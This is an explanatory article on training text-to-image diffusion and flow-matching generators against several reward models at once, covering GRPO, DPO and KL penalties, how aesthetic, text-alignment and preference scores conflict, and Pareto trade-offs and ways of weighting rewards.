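# Training image generators on several rewards at once: Pareto trade-offs among aesthetics, text alignment and human preference

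## What does it mean to train an image generator on several rewards?

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. Developers build one in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to produce pictures like those in a very large collection of captioned images. In post-training, developers adjust the network to improve some quality of its pictures, such as beauty or faithfulness to the prompt. Training involves too many pictures for people to judge each one, so another network, called the reward model, scores them. It takes an image, usually with its prompt, and returns a number, called the reward, that stands in for human judgement.

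A single score rarely covers everything people want from an image. An attractive picture of a cat is useless to someone who asked for two dogs. Many developers therefore score each image with several reward models, and the resulting list of scores is called its reward vector. Training on several rewards means changing the generator to improve all of these scores or, when one can only rise if another falls, to reach a balance that somebody finds acceptable. Most of the difficulty is in finding that balance.

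### From noise to picture in small steps

Most current generators are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow-matching models. Both begin with random noise and remove it gradually.

Training a diffusion model starts with spoiling real images. Take a clean image $x_0$ and add a little Gaussian noise, over and over, until after $T$ steps only noise, $x_T$, remains. The network learns to reverse the damage: it receives a noisy image $x_t$, the step number $t$ and the prompt $c$, and predicts the noise in it. To make a new picture, the program draws pure noise and runs the network $T$ times. Each run draws a slightly cleaner image from a bell curve:

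$$p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)=\mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(x_t,c,t),\ \sigma_t^2 I\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights, $\mu_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the cleaner image, and $\sigma_t$ sets how much new noise that step adds.

A flow-matching model replaces the long chain of small corruptions with a straight line between a picture and a sample of noise. A point on the line is $x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,x_1$, where $x_1$ is now the noise and $t$ runs from 0 to 1. The network learns the velocity along the line, $x_1-x_0$, and generation follows the predicted velocity back from noise to picture. Generation adds no fresh noise, so the same prompt and starting noise always give the same image. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes flow matching as the dominant approach in recent image generation. The paper tr ​ains Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which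 takes 40 steps per picture by default.

Rewards attach to this process once one treats the steps as decisions. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, set out the translation into the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The state is the prompt, the step number and the current half-cleaned image. The action is the next, cleaner image. The policy, meaning the rule that picks actions, is the bell curve above. The reward is zero at every step except the last, where it is $r(x_0,c)$, the score of the finished picture. Training then aims to raise the average score:

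$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{c,\;x_0\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid c)}\big[\,r(x_0,c)\,\big]$$

The translation provides the probabilities that standard reinforcement-learning methods need. Each step is a Gaussian, so its probability has an exact formula. Nobody can compute the exact probability of a finished image under the model, because countless paths through the noise can end in the same picture.

The reward is a single number given after dozens of steps, so it doesn't show which steps earned it. Liu, He and Li (2026) point out in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* that the standard method credits every step equally, even though the early steps set a picture's layout and the late ones refine its details.

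### Following a score

The oldest recipe for learning from such a reward is the policy gradient. It estimates the direction in which to move the weights as

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\; r(x_0,c)\Big]$$

The program generates some images, scores them, and makes each step that led to an image more probable in proportion to that image's score. The formula uses only the score, so it doesn't matter how the scorer works. Black and colleagues could therefore train a generator using the JPEG file size of its images as the score, even though captions rarely mention file size and users cannot ask for it in a prompt.

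Raw scores make a noisy signal. On a scale from 1 to 10 every score is positive, so the update pushes every image up and only the differences do useful work. Some prompts are also easier than others. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that came from language models, deals with both problems by comparing an image only with its siblings. For each prompt the program generates a group of $G$ images and converts each reward $R_i$ into an advantage:

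$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Suppose four images for one prompt score 5.0, 5.5, 6.0 and 7.5. The mean is 6.0 and the standard deviation is about 0.94, so the advantages are about −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60. Training makes the steps that produced the fourth image more probable and those that produced the first two less probable, while the third image has no effect. Adding two points to every score would leave the advantages unchanged. *CANDOR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) notes that the Flow-GRPO implementation instead divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch of prompts. Dividing by the standard deviation of a single group greatly magnifies tiny differences when its images have nearly equal scores.

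GRPO also limits how far one batch can move the model. Let $\rho_i$ be the probability of a step under the current weights divided by its probability under the slightly older weights that generated the image. The method maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho_i\hat A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)$$

averaged over images and steps. Once a step has become more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ likelier, a good score gives no further reason to push it.

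Flow models resisted this treatment at first, because a generator that always gives the same picture from the same start has little to explore. Liu and colleagues replaced the fixed path with a random one:

$$dx_t=\Big[v_t+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t+(1-t)\,v_t\big)\Big]dt+\sigma_t\,dw$$

The last term injects noise, and the extra term in the brackets corrects the velocity $v_t$ so that the noise doesn't change the overall distribution of images at each moment. Sampling was cut to 10 steps during training but kept at 40 for actual use. The gains were large for rewards that a program can check. On GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check counts, colours and positions, accuracy rose from 63% to 95%. Accuracy at writing requested words inside a picture rose from 59% to 92%.

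A different route opens up the scorer itself. Most reward models are neural networks, so calculus gives the direction in which each part of the image would have to change to raise the score. The chain rule carries that direction back through the sampling steps to the generator's weights:

$$\nabla_\theta\, r(x_0,c)=\Big(\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_{x_0}\,r(x_0,c)$$

DRaFT, which Clark and colleagues introduced in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023), backpropagates the reward gradient through the whole sampling procedure. Variants that need less compute backpropagate through only part of it. According to the survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), DRaFT reached higher CLIP and aesthetic scores faster than reinforcement learning did, and it can combine several rewards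 by summing them in the loss. That speed depends on having a differentiable reward. Rewards such as file size or object count have no useful gradient, so developers who want them must use the policy gradient or train a differentiable approximation.

### The pull back towards the original model

Both methods raise the score by any route that works, including routes that spoil the picture, which researchers call reward hacking. The usual restraint is a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, whose distribution over images is $p_{\text{ref}}$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the distance as the average of $\log(p/p_{\text{ref}})$ over images from the new model $p$. Training then maximizes

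$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[r(x,c)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$$

and the number $\beta$ sets the strength of the pull. In Flow-GRPO the penalty is cheap to compute, because at each step it reduces to the squared difference between the new and the old velocity times a known factor. It also earned its place in the experiments. When Liu and colleagues left it out of a run on a human-preference score, the image-quality measures held up but the variety of the pictures collapsed.

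If the new model could take any shape at all, the best one would have a simple formula:

$$p^*(x\mid c)=\frac{1}{Z(c)}\;p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,c)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $Z(c)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof takes two lines. Solving the formula for the reward gives $r=\beta\log(p^*/p_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z$. Putting this into the objective turns it into $\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$, which is largest when the divergence is zero, that is, when $p=p^*$.

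If the pretrained model makes two images equally often and one scores two points higher, the ideal tuned model with $\beta=1$ makes the higher-scoring image about 7 times as often as the other ($e^2$). With $\beta=0.5$ it makes that image about 55 times as often, and with $\beta=10$ only about 1.2 times as often. An image that the pretrained model could never make remains impossible, whatever its score.

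In practice, training only approaches this optimum, because a network cannot represent every distribution and the penalty applies to each generation step as well as to the final image. *DiffusionART* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes what it describes as a more stable alternative, which uses the same exponential factor but applies it in each round to the current model rather than to the pretrained one. If every round were exact, the factors would multiply, and $n$ rounds would have the same effect as a single tilt $n$ times as strong. The method therefore needs other constraints, and it limits how far the model can move within each round.

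### Learning from pairs

The formula for the optimum also opens a way of using preferences without handling any scores. Suppose people have looked at two images for one prompt and preferred $x^+$ to $x^-$. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of such choices, ties the probability of that verdict to the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(x^+\succ x^-)=\sigma\big(r(x^+,c)-r(x^-,c)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

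A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of two points means an 88% chance. *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers can use this equation to fit a reward model to human choices, then train the generator against it with one of the methods above. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) lists the drawbacks of this two-stage approach. Every update needs new images from the current model, several large networks have to run at once, and the generator can learn to exploit flaws in the reward model.

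Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes a short cut. It replaces each reward in the Bradley–Terry equation with $\beta\log(p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z$, the expression from the proof above. The constant $Z$ is the same for both images and cancels, which leaves a loss that involves only the generator and its frozen original:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^+\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^+\mid c)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^-\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^-\mid c)}\right)$$

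For images, this runs into the old obstacle that the probability of a finished picture is out of reach. Diffusion-DPO gets around it with an upper bound on the loss, which lets the computation handle one random denoising step at a time, as *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains. The program adds noise to both images and asks how well each network predicts that noise. Writing $e$ for the squared prediction error, one gets

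$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,T\,\omega_t\,\Delta\big),\qquad \Delta=\big[e_\theta(x^+)-e_{\text{ref}}(x^+)\big]-\big[e_\theta(x^-)-e_{\text{ref}}(x^-)\big]$$

with $\omega_t$ a weight that depends on the noise level. $\Delta$ is negative when the new network has improved on the old one more for the preferred image than for the rejected image. In the description that *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) gives, that relative improvement is all that the loss measures. The generator makes no pictures during such training, which keeps it cheap. It also means that the training never scores the pictures that the changed model would now produce.

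These methods cannot use a vector of several rewards directly, because GRPO needs one advantage per image, backpropagation needs one loss, and a preference pair needs a winner. The most common solution is a weighted sum, in which developers multiply each reward by a fixed weight and add up the results, but researchers have also tried others.

### What the scorers measure

Reward models differ in their inputs and training data, and these differences matter more than their similar outputs suggest. Several build on CLIP, a network trained on captioned web images to place a picture and its matching text close together in one numerical space.

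| Reward model | Input | What it learned from |
|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | image | 176,000 human ratings on a scale from 1 to 10 |
| VILA | image | photographs with viewers' comments, then ratings of the photographs in the AVA collection |
| CLIP score | image and prompt | web images and their captions, without ratings |
| VQAScore | image and prompt | questions and answers about images |
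| ImageReward | image and prompt | annotators' rankings of images for the same prompt |
| PickScore | image and prompt | users' choices between two images for the same prompt |
| HPS, versions 1 to 3 | image and prompt | people's choices among images for the same prompt |
| MPS | image, prompt and a criterion | separate choices for aesthetics, match to the prompt, detail and overall quality |
| UnifiedReward | image and prompt | human preference data on images and videos |

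The first two rows give an aesthetic score, which predicts how attractive people would find the picture. Neither score uses the prompt. The LAION predictor is just a linear formula applied to CLIP's description of the image, and Black and colleagues note that the highest-rated images in its training data were mostly artworks. A rise in this score may therefore partly reflect a shift towards images that look like paintings.

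The next two measure text alignment, meaning how well an image matches its prompt. The CLIP score is how close the image and text are in CLIP's space. VQAScore is the probability of a "yes" from a model that answers questions about pictures, when the question is roughly "does this figure show" followed by the prompt.

ImageReward, PickScore, the HPS (Human Preference Score) family and MPS (Multi-dimensional Preference Score) predict which of two images people would choose. People weigh everything at once when they choose between images, and Liu and colleagues describe PickScore as an overall judgement covering both visual quality and the match to the prompt. A developer who adds PickScore to an aesthetic score and a CLIP score therefore counts beauty and text alignment twice, and no one has chosen the resulting balance between them.

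Vision-language models, which take images as input and write text, can also score generated images. In 2023 Black and colleagues had one such model, LLaVA, describe each generated image, and used the similarity between the description and the prompt as the reward. UnifiedReward is also a vision-language model, and the third version of HPS switched from CLIP to one. For narrower tasks, developers use a program instead of a learned reward model to count objects or read lettering. In Flow-GRPO, the reward for counting is one minus the relative error, so an image with three apples gets 0.75 if the prompt asked for four.

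Many of the scorers used in 2026 are old. Lee and colleagues evaluate their method with the CLIP score, the LAION aesthetic score, PickScore, HPS version 2.1, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, along with GenEval and a check of rendered text. Of the six learned scorers, only UnifiedReward, from 2025, is recent. Most of the others date from 2023 or earlier, and image generators have improved a great deal since then.

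Developers of large systems now treat training on several rewards as routine. *JoyAI-Image* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one example, a system from the Chinese retailer JD with a 16-billion-parameter generator. The developers pretrain it, train it further on selected pictures, fine-tune it on a few thousand annotated examples, and finish with Flow-GRPO. In that last stage, one reward model scores visual quality and another scores text alignment. The developers spend two sentences on this arrangement, and say that it gives a more balanced target and improves both qualities. They don't name either scorer, give the weights or compare the results with a run on a single reward, so their account is good evidence of what developers do but weak evidence of how well it works.

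### When one result beats another

A single reward can rank any two images, but with two or more rewards, some pairs can't be ranked until someone decides which reward matters more. Without that decision, images can only be compared by dominance. Image A dominates image B if A scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one.

Suppose an image generator makes four images for the prompt "a red bicycle against a blue door", and each gets a text alignment score and an aesthetic score between 0 and 1. Image A gets 0.9 and 0.4, B gets 0.6 and 0.8, C gets 0.5 and 0.7, and D gets 0.9 and 0.3. B dominates C because it scores higher on both rewards. A dominates D because it ties on text alignment and scores higher on aesthetics. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A matches the prompt better and B is prettier. A and B are therefore non-dominated and form the Pareto front,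 the set of options where no reward can rise unless another falls. Any sensible way of choosing will pick one of these two, but the scores alone do not determine which.

The same definition applies to whole models, using each reward's expected value, the average over many prompts and pictures, in place of one image's score. One model can dominate another even when its pictures don't dominate the other's pictures. For example, a generator that makes pictures like A half the time and pictures like B the other half averages 0.75 and 0.6. A generator whose pictures all score 0.8 and 0.7 dominates it, although its pictures dominate neither A nor B.

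Lee and colleagues compared the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with four tuned versions. Three were trained with Flow-GRPO on an outside reward. The fourth was trained on CANDOR, their own reward, which measures how much the prompt helps the generator remove noise from its own picture.

| Version of the model | CLIP score | Aesthetic score | Accuracy of rendered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.284 | 5.38 | 0.63 |
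| Trained on GenEval | 0.294 | 5.33 | 0.71 |
| Trained on text rendering | 0.290 | 5.31 | 0.92 |
| Trained on PickScore | 0.280 | 5.91 | 0.73 |
| Trained on CANDOR | 0.285 | 5.45 | 0.70 |

On the first two columns, three versions are non-dominated: those trained on GenEval, on CANDOR and on PickScore. The version trained on CANDOR dominates the original, but its lead on the CLIP score is only 0.001, which another set of prompts could easily reverse. The version trained on GenEval dominates the one trained on text rendering. When the third column is included, the version trained on text rendering is also non-dominated, because its score of 0.92 is far higher than any other in that column. Exact ties aside, adding a reward never removes a candidate from the Pareto front and often adds one. With many rewards, nearly every candidate is non-dominated, so dominance rules out very few of them.

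## Why do aesthetics, text alignment and human preference conflict?

Two rewards conflict when a change to the generator raises one and lowers the other. Sometimes the qualities themselves are incompatible. If a prompt asks for a badly lit snapshot of a cluttered office, a faithful picture won't be a handsome one, and better reward models wouldn't change that. In other cases, the scorers cause the conflict. If a prompt asks for a red bicycle and the generator produces a richly detailed street with a red bicycle in it, people may find the picture both faithful and beautiful, while a text alignment scorer gives it a lower score for including details the prompt didn't mention.

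Two scores can conflict because the qualities themselves conflict or because a scorer measures its quality poorly. In the first case, somebody has to decide which quality matters more. In the second, the solution is a better scorer, and a compromise between the scores would make pictures plainer for no good reason. One score rises while the other falls in both cases, so telling them apart requires using a second measure of the same quality or having people judge the images.

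*Position* (2025), which argues that tuning for general beauty narrows artistic expression, documents a conflict between beauty and fit to the prompt. It tested reward models on 300 samples, with prompts that called for something other than conventional beauty, and the models had to choose the picture that fitted the prompt better. Most did worse than CLIP and BLIP, the networks trained on images and text from which developers had built them, and HPSv3 sometimes did worse than random guessing. The untuned networks could identify the better-fitting picture, so the prompts weren't too hard to understand. Training on human choices had apparently made the reward models favor the prettier picture even when the user had asked for the other one.

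### What the scorers see and who taught them

Aesthetic scores do not depend on the prompt, so they cannot penalise a missing object. An attractive picture of one dog gets the same score whether the user asked for one dog or three. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) compared scorers with people's ratings of pictures for prompts that test composition, such as the number of objects. Across eight categories, the rank correlation between an aesthetic score and the human ratings ranged from 0.04 to 0.20, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order.

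All eight correlations are barely positive. The aesthetic score is nearly unrelated to text alignment, but that alone does not explain why text alignment would fall when a generator is trained to raise the aesthetic score. For it to fall, either the most attractive images must tend to omit parts of the prompt, or the training must damage the generator more generally.

Human preference scorers take the prompt as input, but what they measure depends on who made the choices and what they were told to look for. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) describes how the training data for three scorers differ. PickScore was trained on about 500,000 choices that members of the public made on a website. ImageReward was trained on about 137,000 expert rankings, and its annotators scored each picture for text alignment, fidelity and harmlessness, so it gives more weight to text alignment than PickScore does. HPSv3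 was trained on about a million comparisons made under guidelines that cover both beauty and faithfulness. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) describes another collection, in which annotators ranked pictures on both counts but put image quality first. Two groups could agree on which picture is prettier and which is more faithful, yet produce opposite rankings because their instructions differed. The same paper also predicts that such scorers will absorb their annotators' cultural preferences.

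The resulting scores can be poor measures of beauty. *WeGenBench* (2026) had people judge aesthetics and text alignment separately, so that one judgement wouldn't influence the other, and ranked 16 generators by each automatic score. The HPSv2 and HPSv3 rankings each had a correlation of only 0.24 with the human ranking for aesthetics, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero with 16 generators. The ranking by the benchmark's own aesthetic measure had a correlation of 0.83.

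Aesthetic scores can also be poor predictors of human preference. *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested scorers on image pairs from Pick-a-Pic, the dataset used to train PickScore. The LAION aesthetic score matched users' choices 50.9% of the time, which is close to chance. The CLIP score, which measures text alignment, matched them 64.3% of the time, so it was the better predictor of preference on these pairs.

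### Blind spots

Scorers also differ in the faults they overlook. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) assembled 202 pairs of pictures in which one had visible defects and the other had none. ImageReward scored the defect-free picture higher in 133 pairs, but the aesthetic scorer rated the defective one higher in 118. An object detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs, since a distorted racket can still count as a racket. A generator that starts producing more of these defects may therefore raise one score, lower another and leave a third unchanged.

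The treatment of detail is a more contested case. Ba and colleagues argue that CLIP and the scorers built on it undervalue rich pictures. They write $I(v;t)$ for the information that picture $v$ shares with text $t$ and $I(v|t)$ for the information that the picture adds, and they approximate the CLIP score as

$$\mathrm{CLIP}(v,t)\approx\frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,\big(I(v;t)+I(v|t)\big)}}$$

Suppose a prompt contains 4 units of information and two pictures both convey all 4. A plain picture that adds 5 more units scores $4/\sqrt{4\cdot 9}\approx 0.67$. A detailed picture that adds 12 scores $4/\sqrt{4\cdot 16}=0.50$, even though it also includes everything the user asked for.

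The formula is closer to an analogy than to a proof, because the similarity of two learned vectors need not behave like this ratio. The evidence for it is mixed. Ba and colleagues added a third picture to each Pick-a-Pic pair, made by a strong generator from a more elaborate version of the prompt. All three models scored this richer picture above the users' favourite more often than not. PickScore did so in 75.4% of cases, ImageReward in 58.0% and CLIP in 52.8%, which is close to even. However, the test treats the richer picture as the best of the three by construction, so it assumes that people would prefer it.

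### Training on one reward and measuring the others

The cleanest evidence about conflict between rewards comes from training a generator on one reward and scoring it on the others. Lee, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, using Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and the newer Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (SD3-M). They generated 16 images with the untuned generator for each of 100,000 prompts, and used the images that one reward model scored highest and lowest as a training pair. The rewards were VILA for aesthetics, VQAScore for text alignment and MPS for overall human preference.

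The table gives win rates, the percentage of the time each scorer rated the tuned model's picture above the original's, so 50 means no change. The first number in each cell is for CaPO, the paper's own method for learning from pairs, and the second is for DPO.

| Generator | Trained on | MPS | VQAScore | VILA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | MPS | 61.1 / 58.5 | 49.7 / 49.3 | 64.9 / 61.7 |
| SDXL | VQAScore | 55.5 / 53.1 | 53.2 / 50.6 | 58.7 / 55.9 |
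| SDXL | VILA | 54.1 / 52.6 | 49.6 / 46.4 | 83.1 / 81.8 |
| SD3-M | MPS | 58.1 / 55.2 | 53.3 / 53.2 | 63.4 / 54.4 |
| SD3-M | VQAScore | 54.4 / 52.1 | 55.4 / 53.2 | 59.4 / 52.9 |
| SD3-M | VILA | 57.4 / 53.1 | 50.8 / 48.7 | 74.0 / 70.1 |

In the CaPO paper, Lee and colleagues cite these results as evidence that training for beauty often reduces text alignment, because aesthetic scorers ignore the text. The table supports a weaker claim. Training SDXL on VILA with DPO lowered its win rate on VQAScore to 46.4%. With CaPO the win rate was 49.6%, too close to 50% to count as a fall. The SDXL test used the roughly 1,600 Parti prompts. If each prompt gave one comparison, an unchanged model's win rate could vary by chance from roughly 47.5% to 52.5%. On SD3-M, no CaPO run fell below 50% on any score, and even DPO's 48.7% is within the range of chance.

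Much more often, the scores rose together. Training on VQAScore raised all three scores on both generators. In three of the four runs (all but DPO on SD3-M), it raised VILA more than VQAScore, although VILA scores images without using the prompt. Perhaps images that don't match the prompt also tend to be badly made, so selecting against them also selects against ugly images. Training on MPS also raised VILA strongly, which Lee and colleagues attribute to a correlation between the scorers, since beauty is a large part of overall quality. MPS training left VQAScore flat on SDXL and raised it on SD3-M.

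Aesthetics was also far easier to improve than text alignment. SDXL gained 33 points on VILA when trained on VILA, but only about 3 on VQAScore when trained on VQAScore. This may be partly because text alignment had less room to improve, since the original SDXL already averaged 0.826 out of 1 on VQAScore, and SD3-M averaged 0.908. The experiment is also limited because all the scores come from reward models, and the researchers chose each final checkpoint by its validation win rate, which favours the reward used in training.

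Hong and colleagues found a sharper conflict when they used reinforcement learning to train Janus-Pro, a one-billion-parameter generator. Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score but clearly lowered the scores for correct objects and for match to the prompt. Training on an object detector, or on a vision-language model that scores the match, did the reverse. HPS takes the prompt as input, so giving a reward model the prompt is not enough to protect text alignment. HPS training also led to vivid, over-saturated scenes, while the other two rewards led to simple scenes centred on the requested objects.

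### Rising together, then trading off

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, offer an explanation that could reconcile these results. A generator far from the Pareto front makes many pictures that could score higher on every reward, so several rewards can improve at once. Near the front, few such pictures remain, and raising one reward further usually lowers another.

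The geometry behind this is simple. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the average values of two rewards. A small change $\delta$ in the generator's weights changes reward $k$ by about $\nabla J_k\cdot\delta$. Unless one gradient is zero or the two point in exactly opposite directions, some $\delta$ raises both. On the front no such change exists, which requires

$$w\,\nabla J_1+(1-w)\,\nabla J_2=0$$

for some $w$ between 0 and 1. A run on the first reward alone doesn't look for the shared direction, however. It follows $\nabla J_1$, and the second reward changes in proportion to $\nabla J_1\cdot\nabla J_2$. That product can be negative a long way from the front, so a falling score does not prove that the generator has reached it.

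In the SDXL runs trained on VILA, DPO reduced text alignment, but CaPO scored higher than DPO on all three rewards using the same kind of training pairs. The DPO model was therefore not on the Pareto front, and its loss of text alignment was avoidable.

Ba and colleagues illustrated the conflict by training SD3.5-Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5, on the CLIP score alone. They also tracked HPS and two newer scores, ICT and HP. ICT measures how much of the prompt's content the picture contains and is meant not to penalise extra detail. HP predicts human preference from the picture alone. The table shows the change from the original model.

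| Score | 100 steps | 200 steps | 300 steps | 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | +0.03% | +3.40% | +6.56% | +7.27% |
| ICT | 0.00% | +0.26% | +4.45% | +6.16% |
| HPS | 0.00% | −0.08% | −2.58% | −2.78% |
| HP | 0.00% | −0.05% | −1.00% | −4.38% |

The explanation fits these numbers only in part. By step 200, CLIP had made nearly half of its eventual gain, and the preference scores had barely fallen. Over the last 100 steps, CLIP rose by 0.7 points while HP fell by 3.4. One would expect the trade-off to worsen like this near a Pareto front. But the preference scores never rose with CLIP, and only the two text alignment measures rose together.

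The end of the run also looks more like damage than a trade-off. HP fell by 4.38%, or about 0.034, while all the tuned models in the paper's main comparison lie within 0.005 of one another on that score. Ba and colleagues (2025) had already trained the same generator on CLIP and labelled the result a crash, with the aesthetic score down from 6.29 to 5.18. Blurred and pixelated pictures are not a trade-off that somebody might sensibly choose. *ROCM* (2025) reports a similar pattern after loosening the penalty that keeps a generator close to its original. Performance improved at first, but actual preference then peaked and fell.

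An experiment without any training better supports the first half of the explanation. *TTS-VAR* (2025) used reward models to select among partly finished images. With the smallest search, selecting by ImageReward gave a higher HPS score than selecting by HPS itself. With a search twice as large, selecting by the aesthetic score, ImageReward or HPS gave the best result on that same measure. Light selection therefore rewarded general quality, and the differences between the scorers emerged as selection became heavier.

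The size of a measured conflict depends on which metrics are used to check for it. Ba and colleagues' 2026 paper also reports a version of SD3.5-Turbo trained on HPS alone. It beat the original in 88% of comparisons on HPS but only 37% on CLIP, which suggests a serious loss of text alignment. On ICT, the other measure of text alignment, it won 50%, which suggests no loss. It won only 42% on HP, so two scores meant to represent human preference gave opposite results. These win rates need some caution, because this version had a higher average CLIP score than the original. A few large gains could explain this by outweighing many small losses, but averages and win rates disagree for several of the paper's other models too.

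Hong and colleagues report a similar disagreement. The aesthetic score and HPS fell while they trained the model with the object detector as the reward. Yet the resulting model beat the original on aesthetics, realism and consistency with the prompt when graded on WISE, a separate benchmark, with aesthetics rising from 0.38 to 0.44. Both findings can be true because the prompts were different, but a developer who looked only at the first would have reported a trade-off between text alignment and aesthetics.

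## What happens when the rewards are added up with weights?

A weighted sum turns the reward vector into a single score that any of the training methods can use. With a weight $w_k$ on each reward $r_k$, it is

$$R(x,c)=\sum_k w_k\,r_k(x,c)$$

The weights determine how much one reward must rise to offset a fall in another. With a weight of 1 on the aesthetic score and 20 on the CLIP score, a gain of 0.2 in the aesthetic score offsets a loss of 0.01 in the CLIP score.

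An early system used exactly these weights. Hao, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, trained a small language model called Promptist to rewrite users' prompts so that Stable Diffusion would make more attractive pictures from them. The image generator itself stayed fixed. Apart from a KL penalty, the reward was the gain in aesthetic score plus

$$\min\big(20\times\mathrm{CLIP}-5.6,\ 0\big)$$

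where the CLIP score compares the picture with the user's original prompt. Hao and colleagues chose the numbers to suit the narrow range of CLIP scores. The minimum means that text alignment earns nothing more once CLIP passes 0.28, so above that point only beauty counts.

On prompts from real users, the average aesthetic score rose from 5.47 to 6.26, while the CLIP score fell from 0.28 to 0.26, which Hao and colleagues considered relevant enough. Under their weighting, the fall in CLIP score led to a penalty of about 0.4 points, less than the aesthetic gain of 0.79. If they had multiplied the CLIP score by 50 and kept the same cut-off, the penalty would have been 1.0 and the combined reward would have fallen.

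Weighted sums are still common in 2026. Wan and colleagues, for example, trained the video generator HunyuanVideo on raw scores for visual quality and motion quality, weighted one to one.

Under a KL penalty, the ideal tuned model follows from the formula for a single reward:

$$p^*(x\mid c)=\frac{1}{Z(c)}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\sum_k w_k r_k(x,c)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Doubling every weight has the same effect here as halving $\beta$. The ratios between the weights therefore set the balance among the rewards, and their overall size sets how far the generator moves from the pretrained model. Two images with the same weighted total keep the relative frequency they had in the pretrained model, even if their individual scores differ. For example, with a weight of 1 on the aesthetic score and 20 on the CLIP score, an image scoring 6.0 and 0.28 has the same total as one scoring 6.4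 and 0.26, which is 11.6.

### Rewards on different scales

Equal weights rarely give rewards equal influence. Suppose that, among the images for one prompt, the standard deviation is 0.5 for aesthetic scores and 0.02 for CLIP scores. A typical difference in aesthetic score then changes an equally weighted sum 25 times as much as a typical difference in CLIP score.

If the two scores are uncorrelated, their weighted sum has a standard deviation of just over 0.5. An image one standard deviation above average on aesthetics alone gets an advantage of about 1.0, while an image equally far above average on CLIP alone gets about 0.04. The developer wanted an even balance, but the model is trained almost entirely on aesthetics. GRPO's normalisation doesn't correct this, because it rescales the total after the scores have been combined.

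*Two is better than one* (2026) measured this effect in a language model trained on two rewards. When the researchers added the rewards before normalising, one dominated the gradient by roughly a factor of ten.

The usual repair is to normalise each reward within the group first and add afterwards:

$$\hat A_i=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{i,k}-\operatorname{mean}(r_{1,k},\dots,r_{G,k})}{\operatorname{std}(r_{1,k},\dots,r_{G,k})}$$

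In the example, a lead of one standard deviation now counts as 1.0 on either score, which is equivalent to using raw weights of 2 and 50. Multiplying a reward by a constant no longer has an effect, so nobody has to find a factor like Promptist's 20 by hand. *ParetoSlider* (2026), which uses this step to train an adjustable generator, calls it late scalarisation and credits earlier work in robotics. CaPO instead uses win rates to put rewards on a common scale.

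The correction changes from prompt to prompt because the program computes a new standard deviation for every group. If the images for a prompt match it about equally well and their CLIP scores have a standard deviation of only 0.002, the effective weight on CLIP rises to 500. GRPO's tendency to magnify tiny differences now affects each reward separately. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) argues that this tendency can encourage reward hacking.

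### What adding first throws away

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives a second reason to normalise each reward before adding them up. Its example has two responses to one prompt, A and B, each scored 0 or 1 on two criteria. A fails both. If B passes one, the totals are 0 and 1, and if B passes both, they are 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 in either case, so B gets no more credit for passing both criteria than for passing one.

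The proposed alternative, GDPO, normalises each criterion separately. When B passes only one criterion, the other is tied and contributes nothing, so the advantages are still −0.71 and +0.71. When B passes both, both contribute and the advantages double to −1.41 and +1.41. GDPO then rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts, which keeps their overall size stable and preserves the two-to-one ratio.

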